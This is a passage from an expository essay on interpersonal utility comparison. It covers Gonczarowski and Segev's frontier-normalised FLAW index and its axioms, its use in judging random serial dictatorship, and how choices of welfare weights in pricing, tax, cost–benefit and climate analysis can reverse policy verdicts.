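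IIA then makes dominated options irrelevant. Removing D from the menu doesn't change anyone's best or worst efficient outcome, so the gaps between the scores of A, M and B stay the same. All three scores could still rise or fall by the same amount, but feasibility requires some option to score 0. D can't be the only one that does, because A must score lower than D. The lowest score among A, M and B is therefore 0 whether or not D is available, so none of the three scores changes. A similar argument shows that the names of options don't matter. We put a problem and a renamed copy of it on one menu, where every option ties with its copy, and then remove one set or the other.

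Gonczarowski and Segev connect the weights in different problems through a standard problem for each number of people. For two people, its options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). We can add these options to Ann and Ben's menu by rescaling them to (10, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0). Nobody's best or worst efficient outcome changes, so we can remove either the new options or the old ones without changing any gap among those that remain. Moving from (0, 0) to (10, 0) gives Ann her whole range and does nothing for Ben, so the resulting fall in the index is the weight on Ann's range. This fall must be the same on the combined menu as in the standard problem. Every two-person problem can be combined with the standard one this way, so Ann's range has the same weight in all of them, and so does Ben's.

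Anonymity makes Ann's and Ben's weights equal, because swapping their preferences in the standard problem only swaps the names of (1, 0) and (0, 1). This step sets the exchange rate, much as the polar options did in Peitler and Schlag's proof, and anyone with other evidence about how much Ann and Ben care can raise the same objection.

So far the index could still be FLAW times a constant that differs between pairs of people and trios. Population-size stability rules this out, because three pairs and two trios both contain six people. Suppose one person in each pair moves from their worst efficient outcome to their best. The average rises by 1/2 both in a single pair and across three pairs, so the constant for two people must equal the constant for six. If one person in each trio does the same, the average rises by 1/3 both in one trio and across two, so the constant for three people must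 also equal the constant for six. The same argument covers groups of any size, so the same constant applies to all problems.

Each condition is necessary for the result. Adding 1 to every FLAW breaks only feasibility, and multiplying by 2ⁿ breaks only population-size stability. To break only IIA, Gonczarowski and Segev multiply FLAW by the product of the different primes that divide the number of options. Adding D raises the number of options from 3 to 4 and lowers the multiplier from 3 to 2, so A's score drops from 0.3 to 0.2. (The multiplier uses primes because copying a problem with 3 options gives 9 combinations, and 9 has the same prime factor as 3.) All three indices rank options exactly as FLAW does. Earlier axioms for relative utilitarianism determine only a ranking, so they would not distinguish between such indices.

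The choice of the frontier comes from IIA alone. Gonczarowski and Segev note that if IIA applied whenever each person's best and worst options on the whole menu stayed the same, a similar proof would yield the loss under relative utilitarianism instead. The other five conditions fit both indices equally well, so the reason to prefer FLAW is the one behind Arrow's complaint, that an option nobody should choose, like D, should not change the comparison of the rest.

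### Comparing losses in different problems

Within one problem, the ratio of two scores can be interpreted using lotteries. A's score of 0.1 is 1/21 of D's 2.1, so on this index A is exactly as bad as a lottery that gives D with probability 1/21 and M otherwise.

Suppose Ann and Ben face a second choice among P, Q and R, where their frontier-normalised utilities are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). R is best, and P has a FLAW of 0.2, so choosing A in the first problem is half as bad as choosing P in the second. Gonczarowski and Segev explain this comparison by combining the two menus so that each person is indifferent between their best efficient outcomes on the two menus, and likewise between their worst. On the combined menu, a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of R is exactly as good as one with a 2/3 chance of M and a 1/3 chance of P, since Ann's and Ben's expected utilities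 average about 0.57 in both. Replacing M with A is therefore half as bad as replacing R with P.

Some pairs of problems cannot be lined up like this, because the better options on one menu would dominate the extremes of the other. Gonczarowski and Segev show that a third problem can always link such a pair. If the two problems have different numbers of people, Gonczarowski and Segev first copy each problem until the numbers match.

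However, the combined menu is imaginary and may conflict with what Ann and Ben actually want. If A, M and B are homes and P, Q and R are films, lining up the two menus makes Ann's favourite film as good for her as her favourite home. But she and Ben may both care 100 times as much about the home. If we then treat the two decisions as one problem with nine combinations of home and film, the formula implies that choosing A instead of M loses 50 times as much as choosing P instead of R. None of the six conditions rules out this conflict, because they link separate groups of people but not separate decisions by the same people.

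FLAW thus measures a loss relative to what the people in a given problem disagree about. We can use it to find out which of two procedures, such as two ways of assigning rooms, wastes more of what it could have achieved, but a government can't use it to find out which of two bad decisions did more harm.

### An option that is barely efficient

Suppose a new option E (not the E in the earlier table of reference sets), worth −30 to Ann and 5.1 to Ben, replaces D. This example uses Gonczarowski and Segev's formula but is not theirs. Ben likes E slightly more than B, so no option or lottery dominates E, and it lies on the frontier. Ann's worst efficient outcome falls from 0 to −30, so her range grows from 10 to 40, while Ben's grows only from 5 to 5.1. The multiplier k on Ben's original scale rises from 2 to about 7.8, and the best option changes from M to B.

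| Option | FLAW on the menu A, M, B | With D | With E, if Ben values it at 5.0 | With E, if Ben values it at 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Added option | none | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.37 |

If Ben valued E at 5.0, B would dominate it and the other scores would not change. The jump doesn't shrink as Ben's extra gain shrinks. At 5.001, k is almost 8 and B still wins. Ben can therefore still gain by adding options to the menu. He can no longer use an option like D, but he might propose a version of B that gives him slightly more and Ann far less.

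Gonczarowski and Segev defend the frontier because it contains exactly the options that would have the largest total on some choice of scales. E meets this condition, but its total is higher than B's only if one unit of Ben's original utility counts for more than 300 of Ann's. Excluding options that need such lopsided rates would require someone to decide which rates are too lopsided. That decision is an outside comparison between Ann and Ben, which FLAW was supposed to make unnecessary.

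Engineers face the same difficulty when they weigh several objectives, such as time and cost, and scale each by its best and worst values on the Pareto frontier. Mogami and Tanabe (2026), in *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, give an example in which one objective runs from 0 to 0.5 and the other from 0 to 5. The efficient solutions nearest to the same target are around (0, 5) if distance is measured on the original scales, and around (0.15, 3.5) if it is measured after scaling. Their algorithms were also much worse at finding the right solutions on the scaled version, because they estimated the ends of the frontier badly.

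Solutions like E are one reason such estimates go wrong. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (2025) describes solutions that come very close to the frontier on some objectives but fall far short on others. Search algorithms struggle to eliminate them because so few solutions dominate them. An analyst who can't tell whether Ben values E at 4.9 or 5.1 has a similar difficulty, and the choice between M and B depends on which value is right.

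With the common units of Caradonna and Raines, by contrast, if the planner's unit is a transfer of probability to M that takes equally from A and B, k stays at 2 when E is added, and M stays first. But their theory doesn't require the planner to choose that transfer. FLAW gives the planner a definite rate, but adding an option can change it.

Ignoring dominated options can also discard useful information. In Pearce's kindergarten example, x gives four children an extra toy and lets the fifth die, while y saves her. If these are the only options, the formula gives x a FLAW of 0 and y a FLAW of 0.6. Suppose we add, for each of the other four, an option in which that child dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. These options are efficient, so every child's range now includes death, y becomes the best option, and x has a FLAW of about 0.2. But if the survivors get only 1,000 toys in the added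 options, y dominates all of them and x's FLAW returns to 0, so a difference of one toy per survivor changes whether the formula favors letting the fifth child die.

### Random serial dictatorship

Gonczarowski and Segev apply FLAW to handing out items without money, where a natural unit is hard to find. Colleges assign rooms this way, and governments assign public housing and school places. Under random serial dictatorship, people choose in a random order. Nobody gains by lying about their ranking, because their report doesn't affect which items are left when their turn comes, and a truthful report gets them their favorite of those. The method is an *ordinal mechanism*, meaning that it uses only people's rankings of the items.

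Once the order is known, nobody can improve on the result without harming someone. Before the draw, though, a different lottery may be better for everybody. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must share out a large, a medium and a small room, and all three rank them in that order. Ann values the rooms at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the others value them at 1, 0.3 and 0. Under the random order, each has a one-in-three chance of each room, which is worth 0.63 to Ann and 0.43 to each of the others. If Ann took the medium room for certain and the other two tossed a coin for the large one, Ann would get 0.9 and the others would expect 0.5 each. The best possible total is 1.9 and the random order achieves 1.5, so its FLAW is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Nobody could find the better plan from the rankings alone, because they don't show that Ann values the medium room almost as much as the large one.

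To calculate FLAW for a larger group, we need the item each person likes least among those they receive in some efficient assignment. In general, no fast method is known for deciding whether a given person receives a given item in any efficient assignment, but Gonczarowski and Segev avoid this problem by looking only for the worst such item. For one person, Ann, they go through the items from her least liked upwards and stop at the first one she can take while everyone else gets something they prefer to it. No later improvement will take that item from Ann, because nobody else would give up what they have for it.

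Conversely, Ann's worst efficient item always passes. If someone else held a thing they liked less than that item, Ann and that person could swap, and further improvements would lead to an efficient assignment in which Ann did worse. A standard matching algorithm carries out each test, and another finds the assignment with the highest total, so the running time grows only as a power of the number of people.

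A college usually chooses its method before it knows how much students care, so Gonczarowski and Segev ask how large the FLAW can be over all possible preferences. No ordinal mechanism can keep the worst case below 1/2 − 1/n with n people. To see why, suppose ten people rank ten items in the same order. The first person cares only about the top item, the second is almost equally happy with either of the top two, the third with any of the top three, and so on. If the first person gets the top item, the second person gets the second item, and so on, the first nine people each score about 1. The tenth gets their least favourite item, which counts as 0 on the frontier scale however little they mind, so the total is about 9.

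An ordinal mechanism that treats people alike must give everyone the same chance of every item, because all ten rankings are identical. The first nine people then have expected utilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the tenth has 0.5, for a total of 5. The FLAW is (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4, which is 1/2 − 1/10. A mechanism that favours some people by name also has a FLAW of at least 0.4 for some way of distributing the same ten sets of preferences among them.

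For random serial dictatorship, Gonczarowski and Segev prove that the FLAW never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693). They adapt the proof that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues used to bound the ratio of totals. They first show that the worst case on the frontier scale is no worse than on the ordinary 0–1 scale. On the frontier scale, items that a person never receives in an efficient assignment may have negative utilities. Squeezing those utilities into a tiny interval just above 0 gives an ordinary 0–1 scale and barely changes the utilities of the items that the mechanism hands out.

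As in the proof for the ratio, we then need to consider only people who value every item at almost 0 or almost 1. If someone has utilities in between, we can move those utilities all up or all down together without changing the person's ranking, so the mechanism makes the same choices. The loss changes at a constant rate as we do this, so moving them in at least one direction does not reduce it.

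Finally, suppose the best assignment gives k of the n people an item worth about 1. Each turn prevents at most two of them from getting their intended item, so after t turns the next person to choose can still get theirs with probability at least (k − 2t)/(n − t). Adding these probabilities gives a minimum for the expected total, so the expected total is at most (2n − k) × ln[2n/(2n − k)] below the best total. This loss is largest when k = n, where it equals n × ln 2, and dividing by n gives the bound.

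The bound does not depend on the number of people, n, whereas the share that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues could guarantee shrinks as 1/√n. The difference comes from problems where even the best total utility is small. If 100 people could reach a total of at most 10 and the lottery gave them a total of 1, the best total would be 10 times the lottery's, but the average person would lose only 0.09 of their range.

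As n grows, the lower bound for all ordinal mechanisms approaches 0.5, which is about 72% of 0.693. No ordinal mechanism can therefore have a worst-case FLAW more than about 28% below that of random serial dictatorship. Gonczarowski and Segev call this method "approximately ex-ante efficient", but the 28% compares it with the best ordinal mechanism, not with full efficiency. The lower bound also applies to random serial dictatorship, so its worst case for large groups lies between 0.5 and 0.693, and the average person can lose half or more of the distance between their worst and best efficient outcomes. This is a large loss, because every assignment on the frontier has a FLAW below 1.

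The random order still helps, because by the same formula a fixed queue can have a FLAW very close to 1. Suppose 100 people line up, and the first likes item 2 best and item 1 almost as much. Everyone else cares only about the item with their own number and takes the next one if it is gone, with the last person taking item 1. The first person takes item 2, the second takes item 3, and so on, so only the first gets something they care about. The best assignment would satisfy 99 people, which puts the queue's FLAW at about 0.98.

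A mechanism can do much better than random serial dictatorship in the worst case only if it asks people how strongly they prefer one item to another. For three people and three items, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found a method that uses such answers without giving anyone a reason to lie, and that guarantees a larger share of the best possible total utility than any ordinal mechanism.

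## How far does the choice change the verdict on a policy?

Unlike students who rank rooms, people who buy things reveal how much they value what they buy, at least in money, because they have to give something up. Economists can therefore measure a policy's effect on each buyer in dollars, but they still have to decide how one person's dollar compares with another's. That decision can reverse the verdict on a policy even when everyone agrees on the facts.

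### One price or two?

Peitler and Schlag imagine a monopolist who makes a product at no cost and can tell students from adults. At a price of p dollars, students buy 2,000 − 50p units and adults buy 7,000 − 100p. If the law allows separate prices, the firm earns most by charging students $20 and adults $35. If it has to charge everyone the same, it charges $30. A policymaker who cares only about the buyers must decide whether to ban separate prices.

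| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| A student's 0–1 utility | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| An adult's 0–1 utility | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Average 0–1 utility, equal numbers | 0.25 | 0.19 |

On the 0–1 scale, a buyer's worst outcome is a price so high that they buy nothing, and their best is a price equal to the firm's cost of zero. At that price, the students' surplus would be $40,000 and the adults' $245,000. The students' $10,000 is therefore a quarter of their range.

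A ban raises total surplus by $11,250 but lowers average 0–1 utility if there are as many students as adults. The ban costs students $7,500 and gives adults $18,750, so it is worthwhile if a student's dollar counts for less than 2.5 times as much as an adult's. A student's dollar counts the same as an adult's in total surplus, but about 6.1 times as much (245,000/40,000) on the 0–1 scale when the groups are equal in size.

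The 0–1 rate also depends on the size of the groups. If fewer students make the same purchases, each has more dollars at stake but still counts only once, so a dollar of student surplus counts for less. When students make up less than about 29% of buyers, the ban has the higher average. Total surplus does not depend on how many people share it. Peitler and Schlag see this sensitivity to numbers as a merit of the 0–1 rate and compare it to majority rule.

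If adults paid students between $7,500 and $18,750 after a ban, both groups would be better off than under separate prices, so the ban with this payment would be an improvement by both measures. Since nobody usually makes such payments, Peitler and Schlag interpret the lower weight on the adults' surplus as a way of accounting for the missing payments.

The 29% threshold depends on the reference set. If we take the range over the two policies alone, each student loses 1 from the ban and each adult gains 1, so the ban wins whenever adults are the majority. If a regulator would never permit a price above $35 and we take the range over prices from zero to $35, the threshold is about 35%.

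Whether 6.1 is a sensible rate depends on why students have so little surplus. If they are poor, an extra dollar probably does more for them than for adults, and total surplus understates their loss. If they are just less interested in the product, they have less at stake, and the 0–1 scale overstates their loss. The demand curves could be the same in both cases, so the policymaker would need evidence about incomes, which neither measure uses.

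### How much should a person save?

Peitler and Schlag also apply range normalisation to a single person, treating her as a different individual in each period of life. Suppose she has a fixed sum to spend over two periods, her utility in each period is the square root of what she spends in it, and she does not discount the future. Under the usual criterion, she should spend half in each.

Suppose that her older self does not care what she spent when young. The younger self's best plan is the even split, and the older self's best plan is to have all the money. If we put both selves' utilities on a 0–1 scale and add them, the best plan saves 85% for the second period, because both selves value later spending and only the younger self values earlier spending.

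A government that used this criterion would have a case for very large compulsory pensions. But this recommendation depends on the older self's indifference to the past, and Peitler and Schlag leave open whether that is plausible. If the older self valued past spending as much as the younger self did, both would have the same scale and the even split would be best again.

### Two taxes that raise the same revenue

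Caradonna and Raines apply their common units to a choice between two taxes. In their example, scaled up to familiar amounts, three households have incomes of $100, $100 and $200. At current prices of $1 for each of two goods, they spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their incomes on the first good. A government needs to raise a further $1. Reform A raises the price of the first good by about 0.43%, and reform B raises the price of the second by about 0.59%. (These are approximations that hold for small changes.)

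Under A, the households lose about 9, 22 and 70 cents. Under B, they lose about 47, 29 and 24 cents. Each policy's losses total $1, apart from rounding, so the policies tie if every dollar counts equally, and the government must weight the losses to choose between them.

| Scale | Weights on the three households | Weighted loss, A | Weighted loss, B | Better reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current dollars | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
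| Logarithms | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.88 | A |
| Money metric, reference prices 2 and 1 | 1.11, 1.33, 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.31 | B |
| Money metric, reference prices 1 and 2 | 1.67, 1.33, 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.44 | A |

Caradonna and Raines compare the second and third rows. As the test of gradients showed, the logarithms share a unit (a 1% increase in both goods) and the money metrics do not. The logarithmic scale measures a household's loss as a share of its income. The money metrics give the most weight to the household with the highest income, because that household mostly buys the good that the reference prices make expensive. Caradonna and Raines conclude that the money-metric total is incoherent. The last row, which is not in their paper, shows that swapping the two reference prices reverses the verdict.

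But requiring a common unit is not enough to select reform A. Let x₁ and x₂ be a household's quantities of the two goods, and θ the share of income it spends on the first good at current prices. We can also represent its preferences by √θ × √x₁ + √(1−θ) × √x₂. An increase of 1 in √x₂ raises each household's utility by √(1−θ), whatever the household already has, so dividing utility by √(1−θ) makes this increase the common unit for all three households. A dollar lost by each household then counts in the ratio 1 to 1.26 to 1.41. The weighted losses are 1.35 for A and 1.18 for B, so B is better.

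This unit passes Caradonna and Raines's test as well as the 1% increase does. Like any numeraire, it favours those who value it least, here the households that spend little on the second good. The example therefore counts against adding money metrics, but a defender of A must still explain why a proportional increase is the right unit. They could argue that a 1% rise in living standards is equally important to everyone, which is an ethical judgment or a claim about well-being, depending on what they mean.

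### Weights in official guidance

Most cost–benefit analysis gives every dollar a weight of 1, which favours the rich if a dollar does more good for the poor. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guidance on judging spending proposals, contains a formula that shows how large this effect can be. For each group of people, it defines

welfare weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

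after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises. A group on half the national median has a weight of 2.46, and a group on twice the median has a weight of 0.41. If the formula is right, an analyst who adds up unweighted pounds counts the well-being of the richer group about six times as heavily as that of the poorer.

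HM Treasury allows analysts to use these weights but requires them to show the unweighted figures as well. In the tax example, the household on $200 would get a weight of 0.41 relative to the others, so A would be the better reform. In the pricing example, the verdict changes when the weight on students passes 2.5, which would happen if the typical adult's income were slightly more than twice the typical student's. The Green Book also asks analysts to report switching values, the values of key assumptions at which an option stops being worthwhile. Reporting the 2.5 would let a minister with different views about equality reach a different conclusion from the same analysis.

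The same department uses a different exponent when it compares people at different times. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* assumes a value of 1.0, although it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The standard discount rate is 3.5% a year, of which 2 percentage points reflect the expectation that people will be richer. With an exponent of 1.3, that part would be 2.6 points and the rate 4.1%. A benefit of £1,000 in 30 years would then be worth about £300 today instead of £356. The department therefore assumes that the value of an extra pound falls faster with income when it compares people now than when it compares them with richer people in the future. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the government has announced an independent review of the discount rate.

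The United States adopted income weights and then dropped them. Its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to analyse regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 version asks agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses, but *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines*, from the think tank Equitable Growth, cites research finding that they rarely do so in any meaningful way. In November 2023, OMB issued a new version that endorsed weighting by income. McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, thought this might be its most significant change to the treatment of distribution. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) recounts that OMB rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one.

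*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark 2025), a memorandum from the following month, still requires agencies to show that a regulation's benefits justify its costs, but it also requires them to offset the cost of each new regulation by removing old ones. The offset requirement leaves out the benefits to the people a regulation protects, so the weight given to those benefits does not affect it.

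The choice of weights matters most for policies that mainly move money. Moving £100 from a household on twice the median income to one on half of it adds nothing to the total in an unweighted analysis, but about £206 with the Treasury's weights. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from the analysis the White House requires, which they say often gives no useful guidance (extract in Speck 2026).

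Opponents of weights want to keep the unweighted total as a test of efficiency and report the distribution separately. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, advised OMB to base its main estimates on conventional market values. On the Treasury's own numbers, a regulation that costs the richer household £100 and brings the poorer one only £17 would pass, so the familiar argument that taxes redistribute more cheaply applies.

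If the government won't raise such a tax, though, the poorer household gets either £17 or nothing. In *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, Equitable Growth argues that weights are feasible for many agencies and correct a bias against people with low incomes. Showing both totals, as the Treasury requires, avoids making either one the official measure, but decision-makers must still choose between them when they give different verdicts.

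### Weights that accept the existing distribution

Some climate models use weights that increase with income. In 1960 Takashi Negishi proved that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, each weighted by 1 divided by the value of an extra dollar to that person. He used the weights to show that a market equilibrium exists. In the 1990s William Nordhaus and Zili Yang used such weights in a model of the world's regions to find the best path of emissions.

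Suppose people in a rich region consume $60,000 each and people in an equally populous poor region $2,000 each, and that utility is the logarithm of consumption. An extra dollar then adds 30 times as much utility in the poor region. With equal weights, the model would transfer money to the poor region until consumption was equal. Negishi weights multiply the rich region's utility by 30, so an extra dollar counts the same in both regions and a transfer would not raise total weighted utility.

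The choice of weights also changes the verdict on climate policy. Suppose cutting emissions costs each person in the rich region $100 and spares each person in the poor region $20 of damage. With equal weights on utility, the benefit is six times the cost, because $20 is 1% of the poor person's consumption and $100 is about 0.17% of the rich person's. For small changes, Negishi weights give the same answer as adding up unweighted dollars, so the policy has a net loss of $80 for each pair of one rich and one poor person.

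Modellers use these weights because, without them, a model's advice about emissions would come mixed with enormous transfers that no government plans to make. Elizabeth Stanton objected in 2011 that the weights freeze the present distribution of income between regions and that few users of the models know about them. Modellers could instead weight all regions equally and forbid direct transfers between them. The model would then not recommend equalising incomes, but the emissions cut would still count as an improvement. The wish to keep transfers out of a climate model therefore does not justify counting the rich region's utility 30 times as heavily.

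### Weights without a total behind them

Economists who study taxes sometimes choose weights directly instead of deriving them from utilities. In 2016 Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed *generalised social marginal welfare weights*, which measure how much society values an extra dollar going to each person. The weights can reflect considerations that a sum of utilities leaves out, such as whether someone deserves help or has already paid a lot of tax. An analyst judges a small reform by multiplying each person's gain or loss by their weight and adding the results.

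Itai Sher argues in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (first circulated in 2021, published in 2024) that judgments of small tax reforms commit us to judgments of large ones. He shows that the resulting judgments are inconsistent unless the welfare weights have the structure of a utilitarian sum.

Suppose Ann has $30,000, Ben has $40,000 and Cara has $100,000. Suppose also that society thinks it especially bad to fall behind others, so Ann's dollars count double whenever Ben has more than she does. All other dollars count once.

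1. The government introduces a tax that costs Cara $150 and brings Ann $100, with the rest lost in administration. The weighted total is 200 − 150, a gain of 50.
2. It moves $20,000 from Ben to Cara, which the weights treat as neutral.
3. Ben now has less than Ann, so her dollars count once. Repealing the tax gives Cara $150 and costs Ann $100, another gain of 50.
4. It moves the $20,000 back from Cara to Ben, which is again neutral.

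Everyone ends up where they started, even though two of the steps count as improvements and none counts as a change for the worse. The weights therefore cannot come from any ranking of the four situations. Weights that depend only on each person's own income avoid this problem, because we can add them up, dollar by dollar, into a utility function for income.

The Treasury's formula has this form as long as the analyst recalculates the weights as incomes change. If the analyst uses the starting weights throughout a large change, a cycle can appear here too. Moving £30,000 from someone with £40,000 to someone with £10,000 passes the test, and so does moving it back, because the second person is then richer.

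A defender of generalised weights could reply that governments only ever make small reforms from where they are, so they need no ranking of distant alternatives. That is reasonable for a single reform, but a government could split each step in the example into hundreds of small reforms, and no single one would reveal the cycle. Sher concludes that ethical ideas beyond utilitarianism generally require more than different weights on people's gains. Someone who thinks Ann's relative position matters would need to say how good each whole distribution is, taking account of who is behind whom, and then judge reforms by where they lead.
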